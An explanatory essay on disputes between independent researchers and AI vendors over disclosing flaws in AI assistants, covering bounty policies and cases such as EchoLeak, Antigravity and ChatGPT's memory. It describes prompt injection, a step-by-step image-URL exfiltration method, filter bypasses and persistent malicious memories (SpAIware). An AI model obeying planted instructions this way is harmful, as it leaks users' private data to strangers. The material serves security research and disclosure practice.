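# Disputes over vulnerability disclosure between independent researchers and AI vendors

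## How vulnerability disclosure works, and why AI tools strain it

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a software maker, and later the public, about a weakness that an attacker could use. The finder is often an outsider, such as an academic, a hobbyist or an employee of a small security firm. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it and then publishes. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. Many companies encourage private reports with bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports within stated limits.

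Researchers have carried this practice over to AI products. They report flaws in chat assistants, in coding agents (which write and run code for a programmer) and in the protocols that connect these systems to mail, files and other services. Some of these reports end much as a report about a web browser would, but others end in a dispute. The vendor closes the report on the grounds that the behaviour is outside the scope of its programme, is a "model safety" matter, or is intended. The researcher replies that private data left the user's account, and publishes the findings. Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether a program has a security flaw if it follows instructions written by a stranger.

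### From discovery to publication

In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak the company's internal data. They built a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, and sent it privately to Microsoft's Security Response Center. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a paper named after the flaw, dates the first repairs to the spring and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory and the researchers published their findings. Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVE, a public identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

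The case passed through the usual stages. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, lists them as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In July 2026 five security organisations from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued joint advice on how vendors should handle them, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

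On that advice, the vendor acknowledges a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. Its staff then triage the report, a first review that decides whether it goes further. They follow the researcher's steps to see whether they can reproduce the flaw, and judge how much harm it could do. Engineers write a fix and look for other flaws of the same class. Ideally the researcher tests the fix before release. The vendor assigns a CVE and prepares an advisory with the affected versions, the cause, the remedy and, if the researcher agrees, a credit. The two sides settle on a publication date. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that both sides keep it private. The proper length of an embargo is disputed.

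### Who reads the report, and what the labels mean

Many companies run their bug bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose staff may check a report before the vendor's own engineers see it. In the programmes that HackerOne manages, every report goes to its triage team, according to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst's account of triage work. The team removes the reports it considers invalid, duplicate or in no need of action, and passes the rest to the vendor.

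HackerOne's *Report States* and Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* define precisely what each label on a closed report means. On HackerOne, the label also affects the researcher's reputation score, which carries over from one programme to the next.

| Label | Platform | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | HackerOne | The vendor has fixed the flaw | Reputation rises by 7 |
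| Informative | HackerOne | The information is valid but requires no action | No change |
| Not Applicable | HackerOne | The report shows no valid, reproducible issue and no security effect | Reputation falls by 5 |
| Informational | Bugcrowd | The flaw is reproducible, but the vendor will not fix it | Counts as accepted |
| Out of Scope | Bugcrowd | The report falls outside the programme's written limits | Counts as rejected |
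| Not Reproducible | Bugcrowd | The reviewer could not make the flaw appear | Counts as rejected |

HackerOne allows the label "Informative" for out-of-scope reports, for issues the vendor has already listed as known, and for real risks that the vendor has decided to accept. A researcher who receives the label without an explanation cannot tell whether the reviewer doubted the flaw or believed it was real and decided not to act on it. A report also closes automatically as Informative after waiting more than 30 days for information from the researcher. Google has its own labels, and uses "Won't fix" when its security team sees no need to track a separate security bug. Even after the team has accepted a report, a panel may vote that it is out of scope or "working as intended". AI vendors have added the label "model safety issue" for unwanted model behaviour that they handle outside the security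 programme.

### What each side wants

A researcher who finds a flaw usually wants it fixed, and also wants credit, the freedom to write about it, and perhaps money. The vendor wants to hear of flaws before attackers do, have time to fix them, and spend as little time as possible on worthless reports.

The vendor holds most of the formal power. It sets the scope, the label and the reward. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* explain that many of the organisations allowed to issue CVE identifiers are suppliers acting on their own products, so the vendor often controls the CVE too. HackerOne's *Post Submission Guide* makes a bounty conditional on confidentiality until someone approves public disclosure. A vendor can also fix the flaw without telling anyone, or threaten to sue. CISA and its partners recommend a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research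 that follows stated rules. They also advise vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes.

A researcher's main way to put pressure on a vendor is to publish the flaw. Public attention can lead the vendor to give it higher priority, but publication can also show attackers how to exploit it while users are still exposed. Short of publishing, a researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can present the case to the vendor again. CERT/CC advises all parties to presume good intentions and avoid surprising one another, which is easier when they agree that a flaw exists. The users whose data is at risk take no part in these discussions and generally do not know about them.

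### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows that text as an instruction. Software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers can tell a database to treat whatever arrives through a form as data, and the database will then never run it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent setting. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. For example,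 if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers learned to eliminate SQL injection.

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In the prompt injections that concern security teams most, the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone else who wrote an email or web page that the model reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a matter of embarrassing output. A triage reviewer who makes the same mistake may send a report about stolen email to the people who handle offensive answers.

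### How a picture can carry data out

Planted text does little harm unless the system can act on it. Most of these disputes concern data exfiltration, the transfer of a user's private data to a party not entitled to it. One route for the data, an ordinary image, has turned up in product after product. Suppose an assistant has stored a user's favourite ice cream flavour, and an attacker who runs a server at the invented address `pictures.example` wants to learn it.

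1. The attacker publishes a web page of recipes. In white letters on a white background, the page also asks any AI assistant to end its answer with a picture and to write the user's favourite flavour into the picture's address.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the page. The assistant's software joins the text of the page to the user's request and passes both to the model.
3. The model follows the planted text. Below the summary it writes a reference to a picture at `pictures.example/dot.png?flavour=pistachio`.
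4. The user's browser displays the answer. To show the picture, it requests that address from the attacker's server, and the request includes the word "pistachio".
5. The server records the request. It makes no difference whether the server sends a picture back.

The user sees a decent summary and perhaps a broken image. The steps are the same if the data is a password or a line from a medical letter instead of the ice cream. The entry on the server is an exfiltration log, a record showing that data arrived there, and researchers often attach one to their reports. Researchers and vendors also disagree about how much such a log proves.

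Microsoft (2025) describes the same channel, along with links that the user must click, tools that send data directly, and covert signals that leak one bit at a time. Pictures are the easiest of these to block because the fourth step is ordinary browser behaviour. The vendor can let its application load images only from a list of approved addresses. An outdated list can defeat this protection. Willison's running record, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, includes a 2025 case in which the business software company Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customer data in their logs. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce.

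### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the three conditions that together make such theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that might contain an attacker's instructions, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

But people buy assistants for exactly these abilities. Access to a mailbox provides two of them, since the mail is private and any stranger can add to it. The third is hard to avoid, because almost any tool that fetches a page, loads an image or offers a link can be used to send data out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data, adds to the difficulty by letting users combine tools from different suppliers. A calendar tool and a web tool may each be harmless alone but complete the trifecta together,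 without either supplier knowing about the other.

By June 2025 Willison had listed fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. In almost all of them the vendor had acted promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These cases also cast doubt on Reddy and Gujral's statement that the Copilot flaw was the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a product in real use. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison called the flaw an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

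### Why reports about AI tools are easy to contest

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same planted text may produce a leak on one attempt and a harmless summary on the next. Bug bounty rules were written for software that behaves the same way every time, and they require a flaw that the reviewer can reproduce. A reviewer who tries three times and sees no leak can close the report in good faith, even though the researcher has a recording of the attack working. The success rate matters less to an attacker, because an injection that works one time in twenty would still yield about fifty leaks if sent to a thousand mailboxes whose owners all use the assistant.

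The researcher and the vendor may be testing different versions or setups of a model. A single model may run on the maker's website, through a programming interface and inside another company's editor, with different settings in each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most reporting forms collect little more than the model's name.

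It is similarly difficult to say when a flaw has been fixed. A vendor can train a model to ignore the wording in a report, or filter it out, but David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. If the researcher returns a week later with new wording, the vendor may treat it as a new report, while the researcher considers it the same unfixed flaw. HackerOne requires a new report for any way around a fix, and Bugcrowd treats such a report as unique and eligible for a reward. Both rules assume that a fix either works or fails. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed whatever the model writes. When the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft responded with a deterministic block. A better filter only makes an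 attack less likely to succeed, so it is debatable whether a vendor that responds with one has "resolved" the report.

Hard rules can also have gaps. To prevent leaks of this kind, Anthropic restricted the addresses that its assistant Claude could open. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a gap in the restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap but paid no bounty, saying its own staff had already found the problem, a claim outsiders cannot check.

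Users rarely see repairs to a hosted service. When a program runs on the user's own computer, the fix arrives as a new version, which a researcher can compare with the old one. But a vendor can change an online assistant overnight on its own servers. If a researcher's attack then stops working, the cause may be a fix, a new filter or chance. The standard objection to silent fixes is that fewer people install an update if nobody tells them why it matters. Users of a hosted service have nothing to install, so a vendor may conclude that it doesn't need to tell them about the fix. But then they never learn that their data was exposed in the months before the fix. The Copilot case shows that a vendor can publish a CVE for a hosted service even when customers don't need to do anything.

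It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw in an AI tool. One company may train the model, another may build the application and a third may supply the tool that fetched the malicious page, while the user chose to connect them. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should seldom be assigned to models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. A working group of the CVE programme takes a similar view, according to CVE Board minutes. Application makers sometimes place responsibility on the user. When the security firm Zenity Labs showed in 2025 that a planted support ticket could extract secrets through the coding editor Cursor, Cursor's maker called it "a known issue" and advised users to review the MCP tools they install. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on more than two dozen flaws that Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs project published in August 2025,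 objects to shifting responsibility to users in this way. Vendors' responses to those flaws ranged from quick fixes with CVEs to no fix.

Because so much is open to interpretation, vendors have given different answers to almost identical reports. *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, records that Microsoft had fixed the image leak in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI had answered "won't fix" for ChatGPT. Two years later a researcher reported an image leak in Google's coding tool Antigravity. According to the researcher's account in Willison, Google marked it as intended behaviour. Google's Antigravity page listed data theft through the tool's browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix and that was ineligible for a reward.

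### Whether AI vulnerabilities are a special kind

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes two schools of thought. The first holds that a model's failures lie outside the threats that security teams traditionally plan for, because a model works by probabilistic rules drawn from enormous quantities of data, while conventional software runs instructions that people wrote. The second considers only the outcome, so a command that leaks sensitive data is the same problem whether the attacker injected it into a database or a language model.

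Good evidence about repair supports the mechanism view. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and are expensive or considerably reduce performance. It proposed that disclosures emphasise ways to limit the damage. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) goes further and calls for a separate process for "flaws", which it defines as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Many of these flaws, such as biased output, would not count as vulnerabilities under the accepted definition, and a security team might well reject reports of them.

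Microsoft comes close to the outcome view. It regards prompt injection as a vulnerability when the result is stolen data or an action the user never intended, but not in itself, since all the text a model reads is there to influence the answer. The CVE programme's definition, as NVIDIA summarises it, is similar, because it depends on whether a weakness in a product violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An assistant that sends a user's mail to a stranger plainly violates confidentiality.

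The outcome view is more convincing for leaks through images. The model followed the planted text because prompt injection is hard to fix, but the data left through an ordinary web request that the vendor's engineers could have blocked. A new mechanism also doesn't seem to need wholly new institutions. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how reports from FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, can now go to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they see reason to.

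The mechanism view is stronger when the exit is the function the customer paid for. A browsing agent has to open web pages, and a mail assistant has to send mail. The vendor can require the user to approve each step, which makes the product less convenient, or it can accept the risk and call the behaviour intended. David C offers a third possibility that vendors have less reason to like, which is that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

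## What AI vendors' reporting policies accept and exclude

Reviewers apply written policies when they close reports as out of scope, and these policies differ widely between companies. Piao and colleagues collected the 2025 policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third of the vendors had no way to report a flaw, and fewer than a fifth mentioned AI risks.

### A survey of 264 vendors

The researchers took their list of companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. They chose nine product categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. They looked for reporting channels on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites post their security contacts. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying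 for them, and 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

This left 168 policy documents. The researchers split each one into up to 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and response times, and found 48 vendors (18% of the full 264) that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted 422 passages from those vendors' policies by theme. Two researchers first coded the same 100 passages separately, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then coded the rest.

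The figures for particular kinds of flaw are based on small numbers. The policies mentioned an AI flaw as in or out of scope 140 times, and the percentages are shares of those mentions, not of vendors.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
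| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but the count is one mention in seven, or 14%. The 71% for prompt injection is ten of fourteen mentions. Even if each of the ten came from a different vendor, fewer than 4% of the 264 vendors expressly accepted prompt injection, and one vendor changing its policy would move the 71% by about seven points.

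In the table, vendors most readily accept flaws that they define by their result. Some policies exclude prompt injection, which is a technique, but none exclude unauthorised access to another user's data. The way a researcher describes a data leak caused by prompt injection can therefore determine whether the report falls into an excluded category.

Eight vendors excluded a kind of flaw because they wanted more evidence of harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that such flaws cannot be reproduced consistently, four judged the risk to be low, and two saw no way to patch the problem.

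Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These companies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, describe what they accept and why. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
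- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These companies take security reports but have not adapted their policies to AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** Nearly all of these are the 96 companies with no reporting channel. Only seven expressly refuse reports about AI.

The counts are slightly inconsistent, since 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse AI reports make 53 companies that mention AI, not 48. The word "restrictive" also implies a decision that most companies in the group may never have made. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws does not necessarily refuse reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company had patched one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code.

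Most vendors that pay for reports of AI flaws pay the same as for other flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving vendors in the sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Academic security research is closer to the vendors' priorities. More than half of 260 papers from four leading security conferences concerned attacks on the models themselves, such as stealing them or poisoning their training data.

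Policies also tended to lag behind the attacks they covered. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The paper finds a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but part of its evidence is doubtful because the paper dates a note on prompt injection by the software company Asana to 2020, two years before Simon Willison coined the term.

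The paper acknowledges that its incident comparison is biased. The database depends on press reports and public submissions, so it overrepresents failures that make news and misses flaws that vendors fixed quietly. The sample favours large vendors, and the researchers could see little of private bounty programmes. A more basic limit is that they studied policies, not how vendors handle reports, and a vendor whose policy accepts prompt injection can still reject most reports of it.

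### Where the large vendors draw the line

OpenAI used to exclude most model behaviour from its bug bounty. In its rules as of July 2024, OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly, and asked researchers to report them through a feedback form. It excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless the researcher could show an additional, directly verifiable effect on security. A leak caused by text planted by an attacker could therefore qualify.

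In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, for safety. It accepts prompt injection when an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons. The 50% rule gives reviewers a clear test, but it excludes less reliable attacks that are still dangerous at scale.

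Staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes, which can affect the reward. When the safety programme opened, it paid up to $7,500, according to Quinn, while the security programme paid up to $100,000. The security rewards rose again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The new bonuses include one for high-quality reports, and OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers develop a fix.

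A vendor may reward a report without publishing a record of the flaw. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It would therefore usually not issue a CVE after fixing a leak in the online version of ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft issued one for the comparable flaw in Copilot.

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme and redirected researchers to a paid bug bounty. Under the bounty's rules of the same date, Anthropic accepts flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks researchers to email those to another address. The rules do not mention prompt injection. If planted text makes Claude leak a file, a reviewer could attribute the leak to the code that let the file out, which is in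 scope, or to the response that the model wrote, which is not. Anthropic reversed its decision on scope in a dispute over Claude's Files API.

Anthropic's rules are more specific about Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of this permission step. It still welcomes reports of new bypasses, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Users can also let Claude Code edit files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility, and Cursor's maker has made the same argument. When a report leads only to a new warning in the documentation, Anthropic may pay $100.

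Anthropic pays for some of the findings its bug bounty excludes. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic is interested in jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed.

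Google's main test is whether the attack affects someone else. Before Google had a separate AI programme, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property, but excluded jailbreaks and false answers in the researcher's own session. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported top rewards of $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. One panel now considers each report under both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher amount. A dispute over whether a flaw counts as "abuse" or "security" should therefore cost a researcher less at Google than at OpenAI.

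Microsoft judges prompt injection by its result and publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its rules on AI more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust rewards. Its subsidiary GitHub was one of the eight companies that sent AI issues to an unpaid channel. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

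### Google's list of known issues in Antigravity

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a coding editor with a built-in AI agent, based on Windsurf, an existing editor whose code Google had licensed. Johann Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May. He tested Antigravity for them and reported in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that they were still present. Planted text could make the agent read a file of passwords and send the contents to an attacker by opening a web address or loading an image.

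After researchers began reporting such flaws, Google published a list of known issues. In the wording Brian Lovin preserved, Google conceded that the agent was "cautious" with sensitive files but that nothing enforced this caution. The list included data theft through the browser agent and running an attacker's code by the same route. Willison (2025) noted that Google would not reward reports of either issue while it worked on fixes.

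Before publishing the list, Google (2023) had already said that it would not reward reports of issues it knew about. Such a rule usually means that only the first person to report a flaw receives the reward. In Antigravity's case, outsiders had found some of the flaws and reported them to another company months earlier, before Google's product existed. Rehberger guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team.

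Google told one researcher that a similar leak was intended behaviour, which was hard to reconcile with the promise of fixes. A vendor has no reason to fix a feature that works as intended, so the researcher could not tell whether a fix was coming.

Google also relied on warnings to users. A dialog in Antigravity asks users whether they trust a project and warns that the agent may take unsafe actions that leak or destroy data. The security firm Mindgard objects that users must accept before they can use any of the product's main functions, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what risks they are willing to take. PromptArmor, another security firm, showed that instructions hidden in an online coding guide could make the agent steal a user's credentials. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* criticises Google for responding to such risks with a disclaimer.

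Lumia Security's *The Space Race* describes two reports about Antigravity. Google rejected one because its policy excludes attacks that start on the user's own computer, but it did not dismiss the other. Rehberger thought the flaws he described would be relatively simple to fix. He and Willison wrote roughly a week after Antigravity's release, so their accounts can't show whether Google kept its promise.

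### Refusing a reward and refusing a fix

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting what they pay for, and the simplest argument is the volume of submissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its programme for open-source software. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. It directed researchers to its other programmes and promised an update in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme, had already paused submissions by May, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google had paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, so it was not simply trying to save money.

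Vendors that receive many bad reports are justified in setting strict requirements for evidence. Anthropic, for example, requires a working proof of concept and may close false reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable". Google could also fairly refuse to reward duplicate reports of a leak in Antigravity while it worked on a repair, since paying fifty people for the same leak would not have closed it any sooner. But neither bad reports nor duplicates justify leaving a flaw open once someone has demonstrated it.

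Refusing rewards for known issues gives researchers less reason to test the repair. For example, a researcher who finds a new way around Claude Code's permission step may receive nothing because Anthropic expects its unfinished repair to cover the flaw. If Anthropic is wrong, the researcher's report may be the best evidence of that. Anthropic could reduce the problem by keeping such reports open until the repair is ready and paying for any bypass that still works.

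The argument that a risk is inherent in a feature has larger consequences, because a vendor can use it to refuse both a reward and a fix. The argument is strong for jailbreaks. Google's stated reason for excluding them, which Piao and colleagues quote, is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The argument is weaker when a stranger plants instructions in text the agent reads. Someone who asks an agent to read a web page has chosen to use the feature, but has not agreed to send passwords to the page's author. The vendor can also make a risky feature safer without removing it. For example, Rehberger suggested that Antigravity ask for confirmation before the agent uses tools that could do damage.

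Vendors also argue that some flaws have no complete fix. Piao and colleagues observe that companies making this argument seem to be selling products they admit they can never fully repair. The argument explains why a bounty programme might avoid paying for every new wording of a jailbreak. It is less persuasive for data exfiltration, where the vendor can often block the channel through which the data leaves. OpenAI also undercut its earlier position in March 2026, when it began offering rewards for prompt injections that leak data.

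A vendor that refuses a reward also loses some of its influence over publication. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* makes payment conditional on giving Google time for a fix, though Google adds that "we buy bugs, not silence". A researcher whose report is ineligible has no payment to lose by publishing early. Anthropic asks researchers to keep a vulnerability private until it gives written confirmation, and it does not limit this request to reports that earn a reward. But it also reserves the right to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it closes a report because it sees no vulnerability, the researcher may reasonably wonder whether there is still anything to keep private.

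## ChatGPT's memory: a closed report answered with a working demonstration

In May 2024, OpenAI closed a report from Johann Rehberger as a "Model Safety Issue". The report showed that a stranger's document could plant false memories in ChatGPT. Rehberger published the finding, and in June he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which one malicious web page made ChatGPT send all of a user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI released a fix in September. The case is an early example of a researcher answering a refusal with stronger evidence. The fix stopped the leak but not the weakness in his first report, and researchers were still planting false memories in ChatGPT in 2026.

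### The image leak and the url_safe check

The dispute began in April 2023, when Rehberger reported the leak through image addresses to OpenAI. He recalls in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the company had no bug bounty in early 2023, so he corresponded with it by email and found little interest in fixing the flaw. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft fixed it that May with a Content Security Policy, which restricts where the browser can load images from.

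OpenAI adopted a different design in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's website sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which classified it as safe or unsafe. The browser did not request images from addresses marked unsafe, so the attacker's server received nothing. Willison (2023) found the fix "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains.

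OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so Rehberger tested the service from outside. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he describes trying a separate image address for each letter and digit, of which the service approved nine out of 36. An attacker could therefore still spell out fragments of a secret with one image per character, although this was slow and OpenAI might notice it in its records. Rehberger could not work out why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" failed, whereas he could have read the rule if OpenAI had used a Content Security Policy.

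The larger gap was that OpenAI's server judged the image's address, but relied on the app to request the check and obey the result. An app that skipped this step loaded the image anyway. OpenAI had added the step only to the website, so its iPhone app still leaked. Rehberger suggested enforcing the check on the server, which would protect every app at once. He guessed that OpenAI had avoided this because ChatGPT displays its answers while the model is still writing them. As he had warned, the problem returned with new apps. The macOS and Android versions that OpenAI shipped in 2024 also lacked the check, according to Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

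### The first report: false memories

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by September, The Hacker News reported. The feature stores facts about a user, such as a name or a preference. The model saves a memory by calling a tool, and ChatGPT's software adds the stored memories to the text the model reads in each new conversation.

Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger's account of the first report, tests whether a stranger's text could trigger the memory tool. He tried a Google document opened through a connected account, an uploaded image and a web page. ChatGPT saved every bullet point in the document as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. The image worked too. The web page worked only a few times, apparently because OpenAI had quietly trained or filtered ChatGPT against such pages. Planted text could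 also delete everything ChatGPT had stored about the user. ChatGPT did not ask permission for any of this, but it displayed the notice "Memory updated", which a user could click to see the change.

Rehberger objected to the "model safety" label because the attack damaged the integrity of the user's data, which in security means its protection from unauthorized changes. If a stranger could change the delivery address in a customer's shop account, the shop's security team would treat that as a vulnerability even if no data leaked. ChatGPT's memories are also data stored in a user's account.

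Rehberger said he did not understand OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI could argue that a false memory only changes what the model writes, that users already know its answers can be wrong, and that they can inspect and delete memories. This argument would also fit its bounty rules that summer, which excluded most problems with the content of responses. The argument is reasonable for a false memory that the user likes cookies, but weaker when the memory is an instruction, because the instruction stays in force after the user has closed the malicious document and perhaps forgotten it.

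Rehberger next planted a memory that made ChatGPT answer every question by saying it was under maintenance. Users could not get a normal answer in any conversation until they found and removed the memory. In Embrace the Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger promised to keep publishing such posts to show that OpenAI was dealing with a security issue. The attack made the service unavailable, but a reviewer could still describe the result as a model giving unhelpful answers.

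### The second report: every later conversation

In June 2024, Rehberger reported a demonstration that combined the memory flaw with the missing check in the macOS app. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a malicious page, text planted on the page made ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent each of the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server through images, which could be invisible.

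Without memory, a malicious page could steal only the conversation in which the user opened it. ChatGPT's memory let the theft continue in every new conversation, even though the user never went back to the page. Rehberger called the attack SpAIware.

OpenAI would have found the second report much harder to classify as a safety matter. The evidence for the first was a list of false memories on the user's own screen, while the second had an exfiltration log containing private messages that had reached someone with no right to them. That is a breach of confidentiality and the kind of verifiable effect that OpenAI's rules called for. Engineers also had to add a missing check to an app rather than make the model behave better, and six months earlier OpenAI had already treated the same leak on its website as worth fixing.

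OpenAI closed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger presented the attack on 20 September at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference. The fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but websites and documents could still write memories, and Rehberger advised users to review theirs regularly. The url_safe service also still approved some addresses it should have refused. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that at the Black Hat Europe conference that December, he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from an attacker's server.

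### Tenable's reports

The security company Tenable reported two more flaws to OpenAI in December 2024. The first was that url_safe approved every address at bing.com. Microsoft's search engine uses bing.com links that forward visitors to other websites, so an attacker could use such a link to send data to their own site.

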